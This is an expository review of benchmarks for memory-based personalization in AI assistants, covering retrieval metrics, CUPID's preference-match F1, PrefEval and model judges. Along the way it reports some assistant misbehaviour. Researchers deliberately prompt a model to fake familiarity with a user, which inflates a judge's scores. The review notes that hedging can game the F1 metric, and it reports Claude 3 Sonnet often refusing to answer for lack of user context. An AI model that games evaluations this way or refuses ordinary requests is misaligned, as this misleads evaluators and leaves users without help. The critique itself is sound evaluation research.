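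Models can score higher than people on these benchmarks. In *IP-Dialog* (2025), which tests whether models infer facts about users from synthetic dialogues, people answered 50 questions using a list of candidate attributes. They scored 68.8, about the same as Llama 3 70B and well below GPT-4o's 81.8. The models may really have been better at the task, or the people may have lacked knowledge that the questions required. It's also possible that when a model writes both the users and the answers, other models can guess those answers more easily than people can.

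CUPID also lacks a lower reference point. Kim and colleagues did not report a run in which models saw the request without any history, so it's unclear how much of a preference like the one for Family Stargazing Night a model could guess. Their checks cover only whether the request hints at the preference, but a model can sometimes guess the answer from common sense without a hint. *PRAGMA* (2026), another benchmark of personalized memory, instructed annotators to reject items that a reader could solve by such shortcuts. An even simpler remedy would be to run the models without the history, as RealPref did for its multiple-choice questions.

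### How PrefEval's curation differs

Zhao and colleagues describe PrefEval's 3,000 pairs of preferences and questions as "manually curated," but their manual work was mostly discarding model-written pairs. For CUPID, by contrast, Kim and colleagues built items from all 252 personas and repaired the faulty ones.

Part of this filtering was automatic. People rated 50 example pairs on how likely a model was to violate the preference if it didn't know about it, and on whether answering well took some reasoning even if it did know. Zhao and colleagues put these examples into a prompt and had a language model rate the rest. They adjusted the prompt and the examples several times until they considered the ratings reliable.

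The final manual selection also covered only the explicit form of each preference. Claude models generated the two implicit forms afterwards, and Zhao and colleagues do not describe a comparable human review of those dialogues. This may explain why the assistant reveals the gluten-free preference in one of them. Two thirds of the pairs are therefore hand-picked only in the sense that a person chose the underlying preference.

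Each approach has its own bias. Unlike PrefEval, CUPID did not favor items that models got wrong, so such selection doesn't explain its low scores. But PrefEval discarded most of what its generator produced, including many of the weaker ideas, while CUPID keeps every item the annotators found no fault with.

### The case for synthetic users

Kim and colleagues say they prefer synthetic data to real conversations, despite its limits, because it lets them control how difficult the items are, ensures that the history reveals each preference, and lets them vary the people, contexts and tasks.

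The first reason is the most convincing, because nobody could take a real person's chats and find three histories that differ only in whether two sessions are misleading. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) uses natural conversations about how people want their work done, but it contains only 66 cases from two people who used the same product, and 52 of those cases come from one person. Real chats also raise privacy and consent problems, which *BenchPreS* (2026) gives as a further reason for using invented profiles.

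The second reason is sound too, but it is also why the simulated user has to send that unrealistic last message.

The claim about diversity is harder to accept. CUPID nominally covers eight types of context factor, 16 types of preference and 12 types of task, but the same model wrote all the personas, and the examples show repeated patterns. The prompt asked for culturally diverse names, yet four of the five personas that Kim and colleagues give as examples are called Sarah Chen, Marcus Chen, Marcus Thompson and Marco Santos. All 15 preferences listed for the five personas are rules containing "must" or "should," and they read like a corporate style guide. A real researcher might feel much the same way about Dr. Chen without ever having stated it so strictly.

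### Testing for bias toward the generating model

Kim and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their best model at inferring preferences, had an advantage because an earlier Claude model had written most of CUPID.

They took the 64 personas on which models had scored lowest on average and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each write a new set of contexts and sessions for them. Each set contained 192 items, three per persona. For the Claude set, they used the original CUPID items for the same personas. They then ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on all three sets.

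On each task, the models ranked in the same order every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at inferring preferences, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and then GPT-4o. At writing responses, DeepSeek-R1 came first, Claude second and GPT-4o last. GPT-4o came last even on items it had written, which is particularly good evidence against models having a large advantage on their own items. Kim and colleagues conclude that Claude's lead reflects real ability.

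Claude 3.7 Sonnet could still have a smaller advantage from familiar material. Its F1 score on the full benchmark was 6.5 points above DeepSeek-R1's, so a benefit of two or three points would not have changed their order. Comparing a model's raw scores across the sets is also risky because of how the personas were chosen. The Claude-written items were included because models had done badly on them, while the other two sets were new. Some of the original items probably had low scores by chance, so new items for the same personas would look easier whoever wrote them. This could hide some of the benefit Claude got from its own family's writing.

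The test also can't detect an advantage that all language models share. If they tend to write invented users in similar ways, each model will infer the preferences of the others' invented users more easily than those of real users, and swapping one generator for another won't reveal this. To check for it, people would have to write some of the histories or try solving the existing ones.

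## Scoring whether the model found the right sessions and preference

If a model answers the request for Dr. Chen with a computational argument, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the wrong sessions or misread the right ones. Researchers can separate these failures by comparing the sessions the model retrieved with the labeled evidence, and the preference it states with the target preference.

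### Recall and ranking

Many assistants with memory don't read the whole history for each request. They search it and pass only the best matches to the model that writes the answer. To score the search, a researcher needs labels that show which sessions or messages contain the evidence. The usual measure is recall at k, the share of the labeled evidence that appears in the first k results. *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026), a study of search over personal chats, averages it over all questions:

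$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{|R_k(q) \cap G(q)|}{|G(q)|}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $R_k(q)$ is the first $k$ results for question $q$, and $G(q)$ is the labeled evidence for it.

Suppose a search returns five of the eight sessions for the Dr. Chen request. Only one of the two relevant sessions is among them, in second place. The common measures score this search very differently:

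| Measure | What it rewards | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Any-hit recall@5 | Finding at least one relevant session | 1.00 |
| Recall@5 | Finding a large share of the relevant sessions | 0.50 |
| Complete recall@5 | Finding every relevant session | 0.00 |
| Precision@5 | Returning few irrelevant sessions | 0.20 |
| Reciprocal rank | Placing the first relevant session near the top | 0.50 |
| nDCG@5 | Placing all the relevant sessions near the top | 0.39 |

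The last measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain, gives a relevant result at rank $i$ a credit of $1/\log_2(i+1)$ and divides the total by the best total possible. Here the only credit is 0.63, for the Dr. Chen session at rank 2. A perfect ranking would put both Dr. Chen sessions at the top, for a total of 1.63, so the score is 0.63/1.63, or 0.39.

A recall score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of recall it uses. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) examines the memory system MemPalace, whose most widely cited result is 96.6% on LongMemEval. That score is any-hit recall over five results, which counts a search as successful if at least one of the five is relevant. The paper calls this measure legitimate but the most generous variant. Most LongMemEval questions need evidence from more than one session, so a successful search by this measure can still miss evidence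 needed for the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) addresses this problem by reporting complete recall as well as ordinary recall.

The right version of recall depends on how the history reveals the preference. Kim and colleagues designed every CUPID session to contain enough evidence for its preference, so finding one Dr. Chen session may be enough. Complete recall would be the better test for RealPref's experience feedback, where the evidence spans two or three sessions.

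Tuning on the test questions can also inflate these scores. The LINE study tried 126 search configurations and chose the one with the best recall on the same 100 questions it used for the results. MemPalace's maintainers first advertised a score of 100%. They later acknowledged that they had gained the last 0.6% by inspecting specific wrong answers, and replaced the score with 98.4% on 450 held-out questions.

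### Which benchmarks score retrieval

LongMemEval supports direct scoring because people marked where each piece of evidence appears. Wu and colleagues report recall and nDCG for any system that exposes its search results, and neither measure needs a model judge. Other researchers have reused the labels with their own rules. *HeadMem* (2026), for example, lets each method select 2,048 tokens from a history of about 105,000. It counts an evidence message as found if the method selects at least half of the message's tokens, and it averages over the 479 of 500 questions that have labeled messages.

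Most of those questions concern facts, so a high average doesn't show that a system finds preferences. The broader *LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines 22 retrieval datasets, including LongMemEval and ConvoMem, which has its own category for preferences. It tests 30 embedding models, with nDCG over the first ten results as the main score. Past conversation was the hardest of four kinds of memory for 24 of the models, and the best score on it was 59.6 out of 100.

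Adding a second model to reorder the top 100 results raised one system's score on conversations from 50.8 to 66.4. Across the 30 models, scores on conversations had almost no correlation with scores on a standard test of document search (r = 0.09), so a model that searches documents well may not search chat histories well.

Labels are harder to apply when a memory system rewrites what it stores, as Mem0 does, because its condensed notes may not match any labeled message word for word. *WorldMemArena* (2026), a benchmark of memory for agents that handle images as well as text, accepts a retrieved item if it has the right identifier, comes from the right session or shares at least 75% of its words with the evidence. But a note that the user revised a scheduling proof for Dr. Chen would pass this test without mentioning the preference. The benchmark also has a model judge read all the results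 and count how many pieces of evidence they support, which should catch such cases.

MemPABench shows how large this problem can be. Each assistant shapes its own history, so no fixed set of messages can be labeled in advance. *Why Bother Me Again?* instead used two model readers to check whether an assistant's input contained an applicable preference just before it had to make a choice. They found one in 7 of 334 cases across three memory systems that search for relevant passages, and in 60 of 111 cases when the assistant read a file of notes in full.

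The searches often returned the tasks from earlier sessions but not the preferences the user had expressed in them. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. A simple similarity search returned the reminder but not the objection, although the objection was stored too. Scoring by session could count that search as a success. The same could happen with Dr. Chen if a search returned the theorem about league schedules without the complaint about simulations.

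### Why finding the evidence is not enough

On PrefEval and PersonaMem, researchers often score only the final answer, not the retrieval. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) compares several retrieval methods on both benchmarks by how often the model then picks the right multiple-choice option. *Evoking User Memory* (2026) uses recall for LongMemEval but answer accuracy for PersonaMem. Accuracy shows whether a memory system helps, but a low score could mean either that the search returned poor results or that the model failed to use good ones.

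*Leto* (2026) measures separately on PrefEval whether a preference is retrieved and whether the model then follows it. With the memory system it introduces, the preference reached the model's input in 84% of cases, compared with 12% to 69% for the other systems. When the preference was there, the model followed it 64% of the time with Leto and 32% to 56% of the time with the others. Even with Leto, more failures came from the model not following a retrieved preference than from retrieval missing it.

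The same study also gave the model the full history, which always contains the preference, so recall was perfect. The model still followed the preference in only 3.3% of cases. This fits the earlier PrefEval results for models without a reminder.

Wu and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect on LongMemEval's longest histories. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B the top ten sessions instead of the top five, recall rose from 73% to 86%, but accuracy fell from 53% to 49%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71% to 70%. The extra sessions added evidence but also distractors, which reduced the smaller model's accuracy more.

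CUPID's released data labels every session with its context factor and preference, so a retrieval score could be computed, but CUPID doesn't report one. Kim and colleagues gave their models the whole history, so there were no search results to score. They measured retrieval only indirectly, by comparing full histories with the oracle setting.

Anyone testing a search-based assistant on CUPID could calculate recall from these labels, but should count a session as relevant only if it shows the target preference. Otherwise, a search for "Dr. Chen" in a changing item could have perfect recall and still return the two sessions that show the user's former preference.

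### How CUPID scores an inferred preference

Kim and colleagues use a metric they call preference match to score the user preference that the model states. A right-or-wrong score would be too crude because the model may identify only part of the preference. For example, it may notice that Dr. Chen's proofs should be formal but miss that they must use classical methods.

GPT-4o therefore splits both the target preference and the inferred one into checklists of up to four yes-or-no questions. It then judges how well each preference covers each question from the other one's checklist:

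$$\text{MATCH}(q, p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if preference } p \text{ fully covers question } q \\ 0.5 & \text{if } p \text{ partly covers } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let $t$ be the target preference and $s$ the inferred one that the model states, with checklists $C_t$ and $C_s$. Precision is the average score of the inferred questions against the target, and recall is the average score of the target questions against the inference:

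$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\sum_{q \in C_s} \text{MATCH}(q, t)}{|C_s|} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_{q \in C_t} \text{MATCH}(q, s)}{|C_t|}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

Suppose a model reads the history and infers that "proofs should be formal and avoid computer simulations, with numbered steps and citations of recent work." The first two demands match the target preference, and the last two are unrelated to it.

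| Question from the inferred preference | Does the target cover it? | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Are the proofs formal? | Fully | 1 |
| Do the proofs avoid computer simulations? | Fully | 1 |
| Are the steps numbered? | No | 0 |
| Does the text cite recent work? | No | 0 |

Precision is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.50. For recall, GPT-4o takes the four questions on CUPID's own checklist for Dr. Chen and looks for them in the inferred preference:

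| Question from the target preference | Does the inference cover it? | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Are all mathematical claims supported by proofs? | Partly: it asks for formal proofs, but not for every claim | 0.5 |
| Are the proofs exhaustive and formal? | Partly: formal, but not exhaustive | 0.5 |
| Do all proofs use classical methods? | No | 0 |
| Do the proofs avoid geometric intuition and computational verification? | Partly: it rules out only computation | 0.5 |

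Recall is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375, and F1 is about 0.43. If the model had left out the numbered steps and citations, its precision would have been 1 and its F1 about 0.55, even though it would not have understood Dr. Chen any better.

Precision and recall can score the same detail differently. If a model infers a ban on simulations and the target is a wider rule that includes that ban, precision gives full credit because the target covers everything the model inferred, but recall gives only partial credit because the model missed the rest of the rule. Precision therefore doesn't penalize a model for leaving things out, and recall doesn't penalize it for adding things.

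### What the checklist does to the score

Every question on a checklist has the same weight. The demand for classical methods is the most distinctive part of Dr. Chen's preference, but it counts no more than the demand that claims have proofs, which a model could guess from a request about a proof section. The score also depends on how GPT-4o splits the preference into questions. If it had merged the first two target questions and still judged the merged question partly covered, recall in the example would have been 0.33 instead of 0.375.

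Some preferences are split into odd checklist questions. One CUPID user, a creative writer, wants arguments to present primary sources before making interpretative connections. One of the three checklist questions is whether interpretative connections are present at all. That is a precondition for the preference rather than something the user asked for, but it determines a third of the recall score.

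The written matching instructions also don't make clear how to score an inferred preference that is the opposite of the target. They define a question as covered if the preference would evaluate "the same or similar aspects" of a response. A preference for computational proofs concerns the same aspect as the question of whether proofs avoid computational verification, even though the two conflict. A sensible judge would give no credit here, and the examples in GPT-4o's prompt may make this clear. This matters for CUPID because a model that picks the wrong session in a contrastive or changing item will often infer the opposite of the target. Kim and colleagues do not report a separate test of such pairs.

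Their published F1 scores match the harmonic mean of a model's average precision and average recall, rather than the average of its F1 scores on individual items. The first method never gives a lower number than the second and sometimes gives a much higher one, so a model with a reported score of 55.8 may average less than that on individual items. For example, suppose a model has precision of 1 and recall of 0.25 on one item, and the reverse on another. Its F1 is 0.40 on each item, but its average precision and average recall are both 0.625, so its reported F1 would be 0.625.

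### Listing every preference

The metric includes precision because recall alone would reward a model for listing every preference in the history instead of choosing between sessions. A contrastive history can contain six different preferences: the target, the contrasting one and four others. If the target has four checklist questions and the other five preferences have three each, a complete list would contain 19 questions. Without a limit on checklist length, recall would be 1, but precision would be only 4/19, or 0.21. The F1 would be 0.35, lower than for the partial inference about Dr. Chen.

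Kim and colleagues also block this strategy in their prompt, which asks for the most likely preferences in one sentence of at most 30 words and warns the model that it will lose points for incorrect details. GPT-4o's limit of four questions per checklist also applies to the inferred preference.

However, a model can hedge between two preferences within 30 words. Suppose it always gives both Dr. Chen's rule and Dr. Park's, and GPT-4o takes two questions from each. Precision would be 0.50, but recall could still be 1 because GPT-4o compares the target's questions with the whole inferred sentence rather than with its shortened checklist. The F1 would then be 0.67, while a model that picked one of the two rules at random and stated it perfectly would average 0.50.

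So an inference that contains both rules can score higher than an honest guess, even though an assistant could not follow both. Kim and colleagues report no deliberate hedging of this kind. But all ten of their models had higher recall than precision, so it helps to look at precision and recall separately before comparing F1 scores.

### How well people and GPT-4o agree

Matching depends partly on judgment. In the example, one person might say that "formal" partly covers "exhaustive and formal," while another might say it doesn't because exhaustiveness is the harder demand. Changing that score from 0.5 to 0 would lower recall from 0.375 to 0.25.

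The alpha of 0.467 among human raters comes from 240 new pairs, each with one preference and one checklist, which Kim and colleagues divided among 90 annotators. This agreement is only moderate, so a score for a single item is uncertain whoever does the matching. Averages over the whole benchmark can be less uncertain because random disagreements mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent tendency to be generous or strict.

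GPT-4o's alpha of 0.769 against the majority vote covers 762 checklist questions. The researchers dropped questions without a majority, which eliminated two pairs entirely, and set aside eight more pairs as examples for GPT-4o's prompt, leaving 230 pairs for the test. They don't report how many questions they dropped. The dropped questions were the hardest to rate, and GPT-4o still has to score similar ones when it runs the benchmark, so its agreement with people may be lower in normal use.

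This result supports using GPT-4o in place of a small panel of annotators for the matching step. It doesn't validate GPT-4o's earlier step of writing the checklists, because the annotators were given finished checklists. It also doesn't show that a higher F1 means the model has understood the user better. One way to test this would be to ask people which of two inferred preferences is closer to the target, then check how often the one they chose also had the higher F1.

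### PrefMatcher-7B

Scoring a model on CUPID with GPT-4o means paying for several calls per item, so Kim and colleagues trained a cheaper replacement for the matching step, PrefMatcher-7B, from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They generated histories for 64 new personas and had Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-R1 infer the preferences. GPT-4o then matched those inferences with the targets, and they trained PrefMatcher-7B on the resulting 4,224 sets of ratings.

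PrefMatcher's alpha against the human majority was 0.748, slightly below GPT-4o's 0.769, which suggests that the small model lost little by imitating the larger one. This is the more independent of PrefMatcher's two test results because people supplied the ratings. However, both models' figures come from a test that left out the most disputed questions and covered only matching.

The other result is a correlation of 0.997 between the average scores that PrefMatcher and GPT-4o gave to the ten models in CUPID. The two judges' overall F1 scores also differed by at most 1.4 points, which a high correlation alone would not guarantee, and both judges ranked the ten models in the same order. For a rough ranking of models like these, a researcher could use PrefMatcher and expect nearly the same result as with GPT-4o.

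But this agreement is not independent evidence that the ranking is right. PrefMatcher was trained on GPT-4o's ratings, so it probably learned GPT-4o's mistakes too. If GPT-4o rates vague inferences too highly, for example, PrefMatcher will tend to do the same, and the correlation will stay high. Three of the ten models in the comparison also generated the inferences in PrefMatcher's training data, so it was already trained on their writing style.

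The ten models' F1 scores also ranged widely, from 28.6 to 55.8, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. PrefMatcher is not reliable enough to separate two strong models that differ by a point. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, for instance, were 0.1 points apart when scored by GPT-4o and 0.4 when scored by PrefMatcher. Newer models may also phrase their inferences in ways that neither judge has been tested on.

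PrefMatcher replaces only part of the scoring procedure because it needs a preference and a finished checklist as input. CUPID supplies the checklist for each target preference, so PrefMatcher can calculate recall without another model. For precision, another model still has to split each inferred preference into questions, and a different splitter may produce different scores.

Temperature can also affect the ratings. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4o at 0, which makes its output as repeatable as possible. The sample code on PrefMatcher's download page (kixlab's *prefmatcher-7b*) uses 0.7, so two runs on the same inference may give different ratings. Anyone comparing models with PrefMatcher should set the temperature to 0 and have people rate a sample of the new models' inferences.

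## Scoring the response and checking the judge

An assistant can infer that Dr. Chen wants classical proofs and still write an outline that relies on simulations, so a benchmark has to score the response as well as the inference. Most benchmarks use a model judge for this, with judgments that range from yes-or-no answers to a mark out of ten.

### PrefEval's four questions

Zhao and colleagues use Claude 3 Sonnet to judge each response in PrefEval. It answers four separate questions: whether the response violates the preference, whether it acknowledges the preference, whether it invents a preference, and whether it is helpful. A fixed table matches combinations of answers to four types of error, and a response that fits none of them counts as following the preference.

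| Error | Violates? | Acknowledges? | Invents? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency violation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hallucination violation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preference-unaware violation | Yes | No | Not used | Yes |
| Unhelpful response | No | Yes or no | Not used | No |

Suppose the user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans, and a model replies, "Since jazz isn't your thing, take a cooking class and then spend the evening at Preservation Hall." Preservation Hall is a jazz venue, so the answers are yes, yes, no and yes, and the response is an inconsistency violation. If the reply had begun "Since you love jazz," it would be a hallucination violation. If it had left out the opening remark, it would be a preference-unaware violation. If the model had only asked about the user's tastes without recommending anything, it would be an unhelpful response.

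Sorting errors by type reveals changes that a single accuracy figure would not show. With ten turns between the preference and the question, models without a reminder mostly made preference-unaware errors. Reminders and other prompts reduced these, but the models then sometimes contradicted a preference they had just acknowledged, or invented one. Claude 3 Sonnet also often refused to answer, saying it lacked context about the user.

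No row in the table covers a response that both violates the preference and is unhelpful. The published rules would count such a response as correct, though these responses are probably rare.

To check the judge, Zhao and colleagues reviewed 200 randomly chosen evaluations by hand and found that 5% were wrong. With that sample size, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 9%. An error of this size hardly affects a large difference, such as o1-preview's rise from 50% to 98% with a reminder. It matters more for low scores, because a model that followed no preferences would still score 5% if the judge wrongly passed 5% of failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, followed 7% of restaurant preferences after ten turns and 2% after 300.

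Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of the mistakes were of this kind. They also don't give an agreement coefficient, which would be useful where more than 90% of responses fail, because a judge could be right that often by failing every response.

### CUPID's mark out of ten

Yes-or-no questions suit PrefEval because a list of attractions either includes a jazz club or doesn't. The CUPID preference for Dr. Chen has several parts, and a response may satisfy only some of them. Kim and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o rate each CUPID response from 1 to 10 on how well it satisfies the target preference. GPT-4o receives the preference and its checklist, which should make the ratings more consistent, but it gives one overall score rather than a count of satisfied items. An outline with full classical proofs and a single appeal to geometric intuition might get a 7, but a judge using PrefEval's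 questions would probably record a violation.

A score out of ten is harder to interpret than a percentage. On CUPID, the ten models averaged between 4.76 and 7.68 with full histories, and between 7.36 and 9.72 when given the target preference. The second range shows what models can score when they don't have to infer anything. CUPID has no baseline without the history to give a similar reference for low scores, so Mistral 7B's 4.76 may be mostly credit for things any competent response would contain.

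The human ratings that support using GPT-4o as a judge in CUPID cover a different task, matching preferences with checklist items, so they don't show that people would give a response a 7 when GPT-4o does. GPT-4o was also one of the ten tested models, so it rated its own responses. It placed sixth, which makes strong favoritism unlikely but doesn't rule out a small bias.

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet date from 2024. Anyone who replaces them with a newer judge should also use it to rescore the older responses. Otherwise, a change in the judge's strictness could be mistaken for a change in the models.

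### Whether a cheaper task can replace the written response

Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge. In PrefEval's version, the model chooses from four options, only one of which fits the user's preference, and a program checks the choice. Zhao and colleagues suggest this task for researchers who can't run a judge, because its results correlate with those for written responses (r = 0.73). They calculated the correlation across six models, five methods and 12 history lengths, averaging each combination over 20 topics.

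This correlation combines results across models, history lengths and prompts. Longer histories lower scores on both tasks and reminders raise them, so the scores would correlate to some extent even if the two tasks ranked the models differently. The overall figure therefore doesn't show whether the rankings agree at one length and with one prompt, which is what someone choosing a model wants to know.

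Multiple choice is also much easier than writing a response. With about 3,000 tokens of history and no reminder, the six models chose correctly between 42% and 74% of the time. In written responses at that length, most models followed fewer than 10% of preferences. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, which explains part of the gap. The options probably also act as a mild reminder, since a choice between three jazz tours and a cooking class suggests that jazz is somehow relevant.

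The two tasks can give opposite results for the same method, so a researcher who runs only the multiple-choice task could reject a method that improves written responses. In one method, the model answers, critiques its answer against the user's preferences and then revises it. This improved written responses but lowered multiple-choice scores for the Claude models and Mistral 8x7B. When these models couldn't find the preference, they tended to invent one and switch to another option at random.

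To save on evaluation, Kim and colleagues instead recommend running only CUPID's inference task and scoring it with PrefMatcher-7B. Across their ten models, the F1 score for inferring preferences correlated with the average response score at 0.764 (p = 0.010). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.94. The correlation also falls to about 0.63 without Mistral 7B, which came last on both tasks.

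Some models rank very differently on the two tasks:

| Model | Inference F1 | Rank | Response score | Rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 1 | 7.16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 2 | 7.68 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.6 | 4 | 5.78 | 8 |
| o3-mini | 39.5 | 7 | 6.76 | 3 |

The top two models swap places, but the change for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more worrying. It was fairly good at inferring preferences when asked, and it scored 9.41 when given the target preference. Its low score when given the full history suggests that it often failed to infer the preference and apply it in the same response. An inference test would not detect this failure, so it is a poor way to choose an assistant, though it is reasonable for comparing methods of extracting preferences.

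### HiCUPID's small judge

Researchers can also keep the written response and train a cheaper judge to score it. Mok, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs as Personalized Assistants*, did this for HiCUPID, a separate benchmark from CUPID. HiCUPID has 1,500 invented users, with histories of about 17,000 tokens. GPT-4o was given each user's details and wrote a personalized reference answer to each question. For example, when a fan of Salvador Dalí asks what defines surrealism, the reference answer refers to Dalí's work.

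To score a model, GPT-4o compares its response with the reference answer, explains the comparison, and then picks a winner or declares a tie. Mok and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about three billion parameters, to imitate these verdicts. They then compared both judges with people on 100 responses, using ten human evaluators for each tested model. The scores below count a win over the reference as one point and a tie as half, on a scale from 0 to 100:

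| Tested model | People | GPT-4o | Small judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.6 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| Qwen | 25.3 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mistral | 22.8 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

The small judge agreed with people only in part, though Mok and colleagues conclude that it closely mirrors human preferences. It put Qwen third and Mistral last, as people did, but people preferred Llama to GPT-4o mini and both judges reversed that order. The small judge also exaggerated the differences between models. Its scores span 12.7 points, compared with 4.2 for people, mostly because it gave GPT-4o mini 8.1 points more than people did.

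GPT-4o may favor a smaller model from its own family, and a judge trained on its verdicts would learn the same bias. With only 100 responses, chance could also explain the reversal. Still, both judges did better than BLEU and ROUGE-L, standard measures of word overlap with a reference text, which both ranked Llama last.

### Judges that reward the appearance of personalization

The judges above compare each response with a preference, a checklist or a reference answer. Other benchmarks ask a judge to read the user's history and rate how well the response suits them. *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained* (2026) objects that nobody can inspect where such a judge draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses. It proposes checking explicit constraints instead, so researchers can trace a score to its causes.

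A more serious objection is that the judge may reward good writing in general, or phrases like "given your interest in machine learning" in an otherwise generic response, rather than personalization. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that several open-weight judges gave higher scores to responses that mentioned a user's attributes outright, while such mentions had little effect on people's judgments. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four model judges predicted users' satisfaction with personalized research tools no better than always guessing the most common answer.

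Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested the objection by having a model fake personalization. They told Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. For comparison, they also ran it with no special instruction and with an instruction to be warm, and they ran a much smaller Qwen model with no instruction. Each version answered the same 100 prompts, and another model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the responses on a scale that was supposed to run from 1 to 10:

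| Version | General quality | Personalization, no user information | Personalization, random traits | Personalization, invented persona |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 27B, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| 27B, fake familiarity | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| 27B, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| 0.8B, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

The column headings show what the judge knew about the user. Two averages in the last column are below 1, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 10. The judge may have given some zeros, or the researchers may have counted failed ratings as zeros. Spohn and colleagues use figures from this column in their introduction, but the other columns are better evidence.

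When the judge knew nothing about the user, fake familiarity raised the personalization score from 1.90 to 8.89, even though general quality fell. This was the largest increase but also the least surprising, since a judge without user information can only rate whether a response looks personal. The scores based on random traits are more relevant to real benchmarks, and fake familiarity raised those by about 0.6 points and warmth by about 0.7.

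General ability mattered more, as the larger model scored about 1.5 points higher than the small one on the same measure even though neither had any information about the user. A benchmark with such a judge could rank a more capable model above a better personalized one. CUPID's judge should be less vulnerable because it checks for a specific preference, but the benchmark's top two models are only 0.52 points apart, so even a small bias could change their order.

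### How APM cancels the judge's bias

Spohn and colleagues designed Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), a benchmark of style preferences in which good writing and fake familiarity do not raise scores on average. Each invented user has a trait that shows in their writing, such as enthusiasm, and a preference about some quality of the response, such as persuasiveness. A hidden random mapping connects traits to preferences. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive responses in one run, and in another they might want the opposite or care about a different quality.

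Let $a_{u,i}$ be 1 if user $u$ shows trait $i$, −1 if they show its opposite, and 0 if the trait plays no part. The mapping is a table of numbers $C$, in which $C_{ji}$ says how strongly trait $i$ makes a user want or avoid quality $j$. The judge gives response $y$ a score $J_j(y)$ for each quality, and the reward weights these scores by what the user wants:

$$r = \sum_{j,i} C_{ji}\, a_{u,i}\, J_j(y)$$

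Spohn and colleagues prove that a model that ignores the user's history has an expected reward of zero under any judge. The proof needs two conditions. Every entry of $C$ must average zero over the random draws, and $C$ must be independent of the user's traits, the request and the model's response $y_0$. Independence allows $C$ to be separated from the rest of each term:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{j,i} \mathbb{E}\big[C_{ji}\, a_{u,i}\, J_j(y_0)\big] = \sum_{j,i} \mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_{u,i}\, J_j(y_0)\big] = 0$$

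Each term contains $\mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]$, which is zero, so the sum is zero. The judge's scores appear only in the other factor, so no bias in them can change the result.

For example, suppose there is one trait, enthusiasm, and one quality, persuasiveness. The mapping is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so an enthusiastic user is equally likely to want or not want persuasive responses. If a biased judge gives everything the model writes a 9 for persuasiveness, the reward is +9 half the time and −9 the other half, so it averages zero. A harsh judge that always gives a 2 produces rewards of +2 or −2, which also average zero.

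A system that has learned the mapping can do better. It writes persuasively when the user wants that, earning +9, and plainly when the user doesn't. If the judge gives the plain response a 3, the reward is −3, and the average over the two cases is +3.

A second theorem covers comparisons between two responses that both ignore the history. If any set of user preferences is as likely as its exact opposite, each response should win half the time, counting a tie as half a win, because reversing the preferences turns every win into a loss.

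These results remove bias from the baseline, but they don't make the judge accurate. If a judge gave every response a 5 for persuasiveness, even perfect personalization would get no credit. Spohn and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b partly because its scores for following a quality and avoiding it tended to move in opposite directions, as they should. They don't report a comparison with human ratings.

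### What APM found and what it leaves out

Spohn and colleagues tested three ways to personalize responses. Routing uses a small classifier to predict the user's strongest style preference from their past prompts, then adds an instruction such as "be persuasive." Retrieval finds three similar users in the training data and gives the model either examples of responses they liked and disliked or summaries of their preferences. The soft-prompt method converts the history into a list of numbers that the model processes like an extra word.

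All three methods learned from 4,000 training users, whose simulated ratings revealed which responses they preferred. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 new users with two earlier prompts each. The table shows how many users got a higher-scoring response than the ordinary model's for each user who got a lower-scoring one:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No personalization | 1.01 | 1.04 |
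| Retrieval with examples | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval with summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Soft prompt | 1.00 | Not reported |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing, oracle setting | 1.64 | 2.88 |

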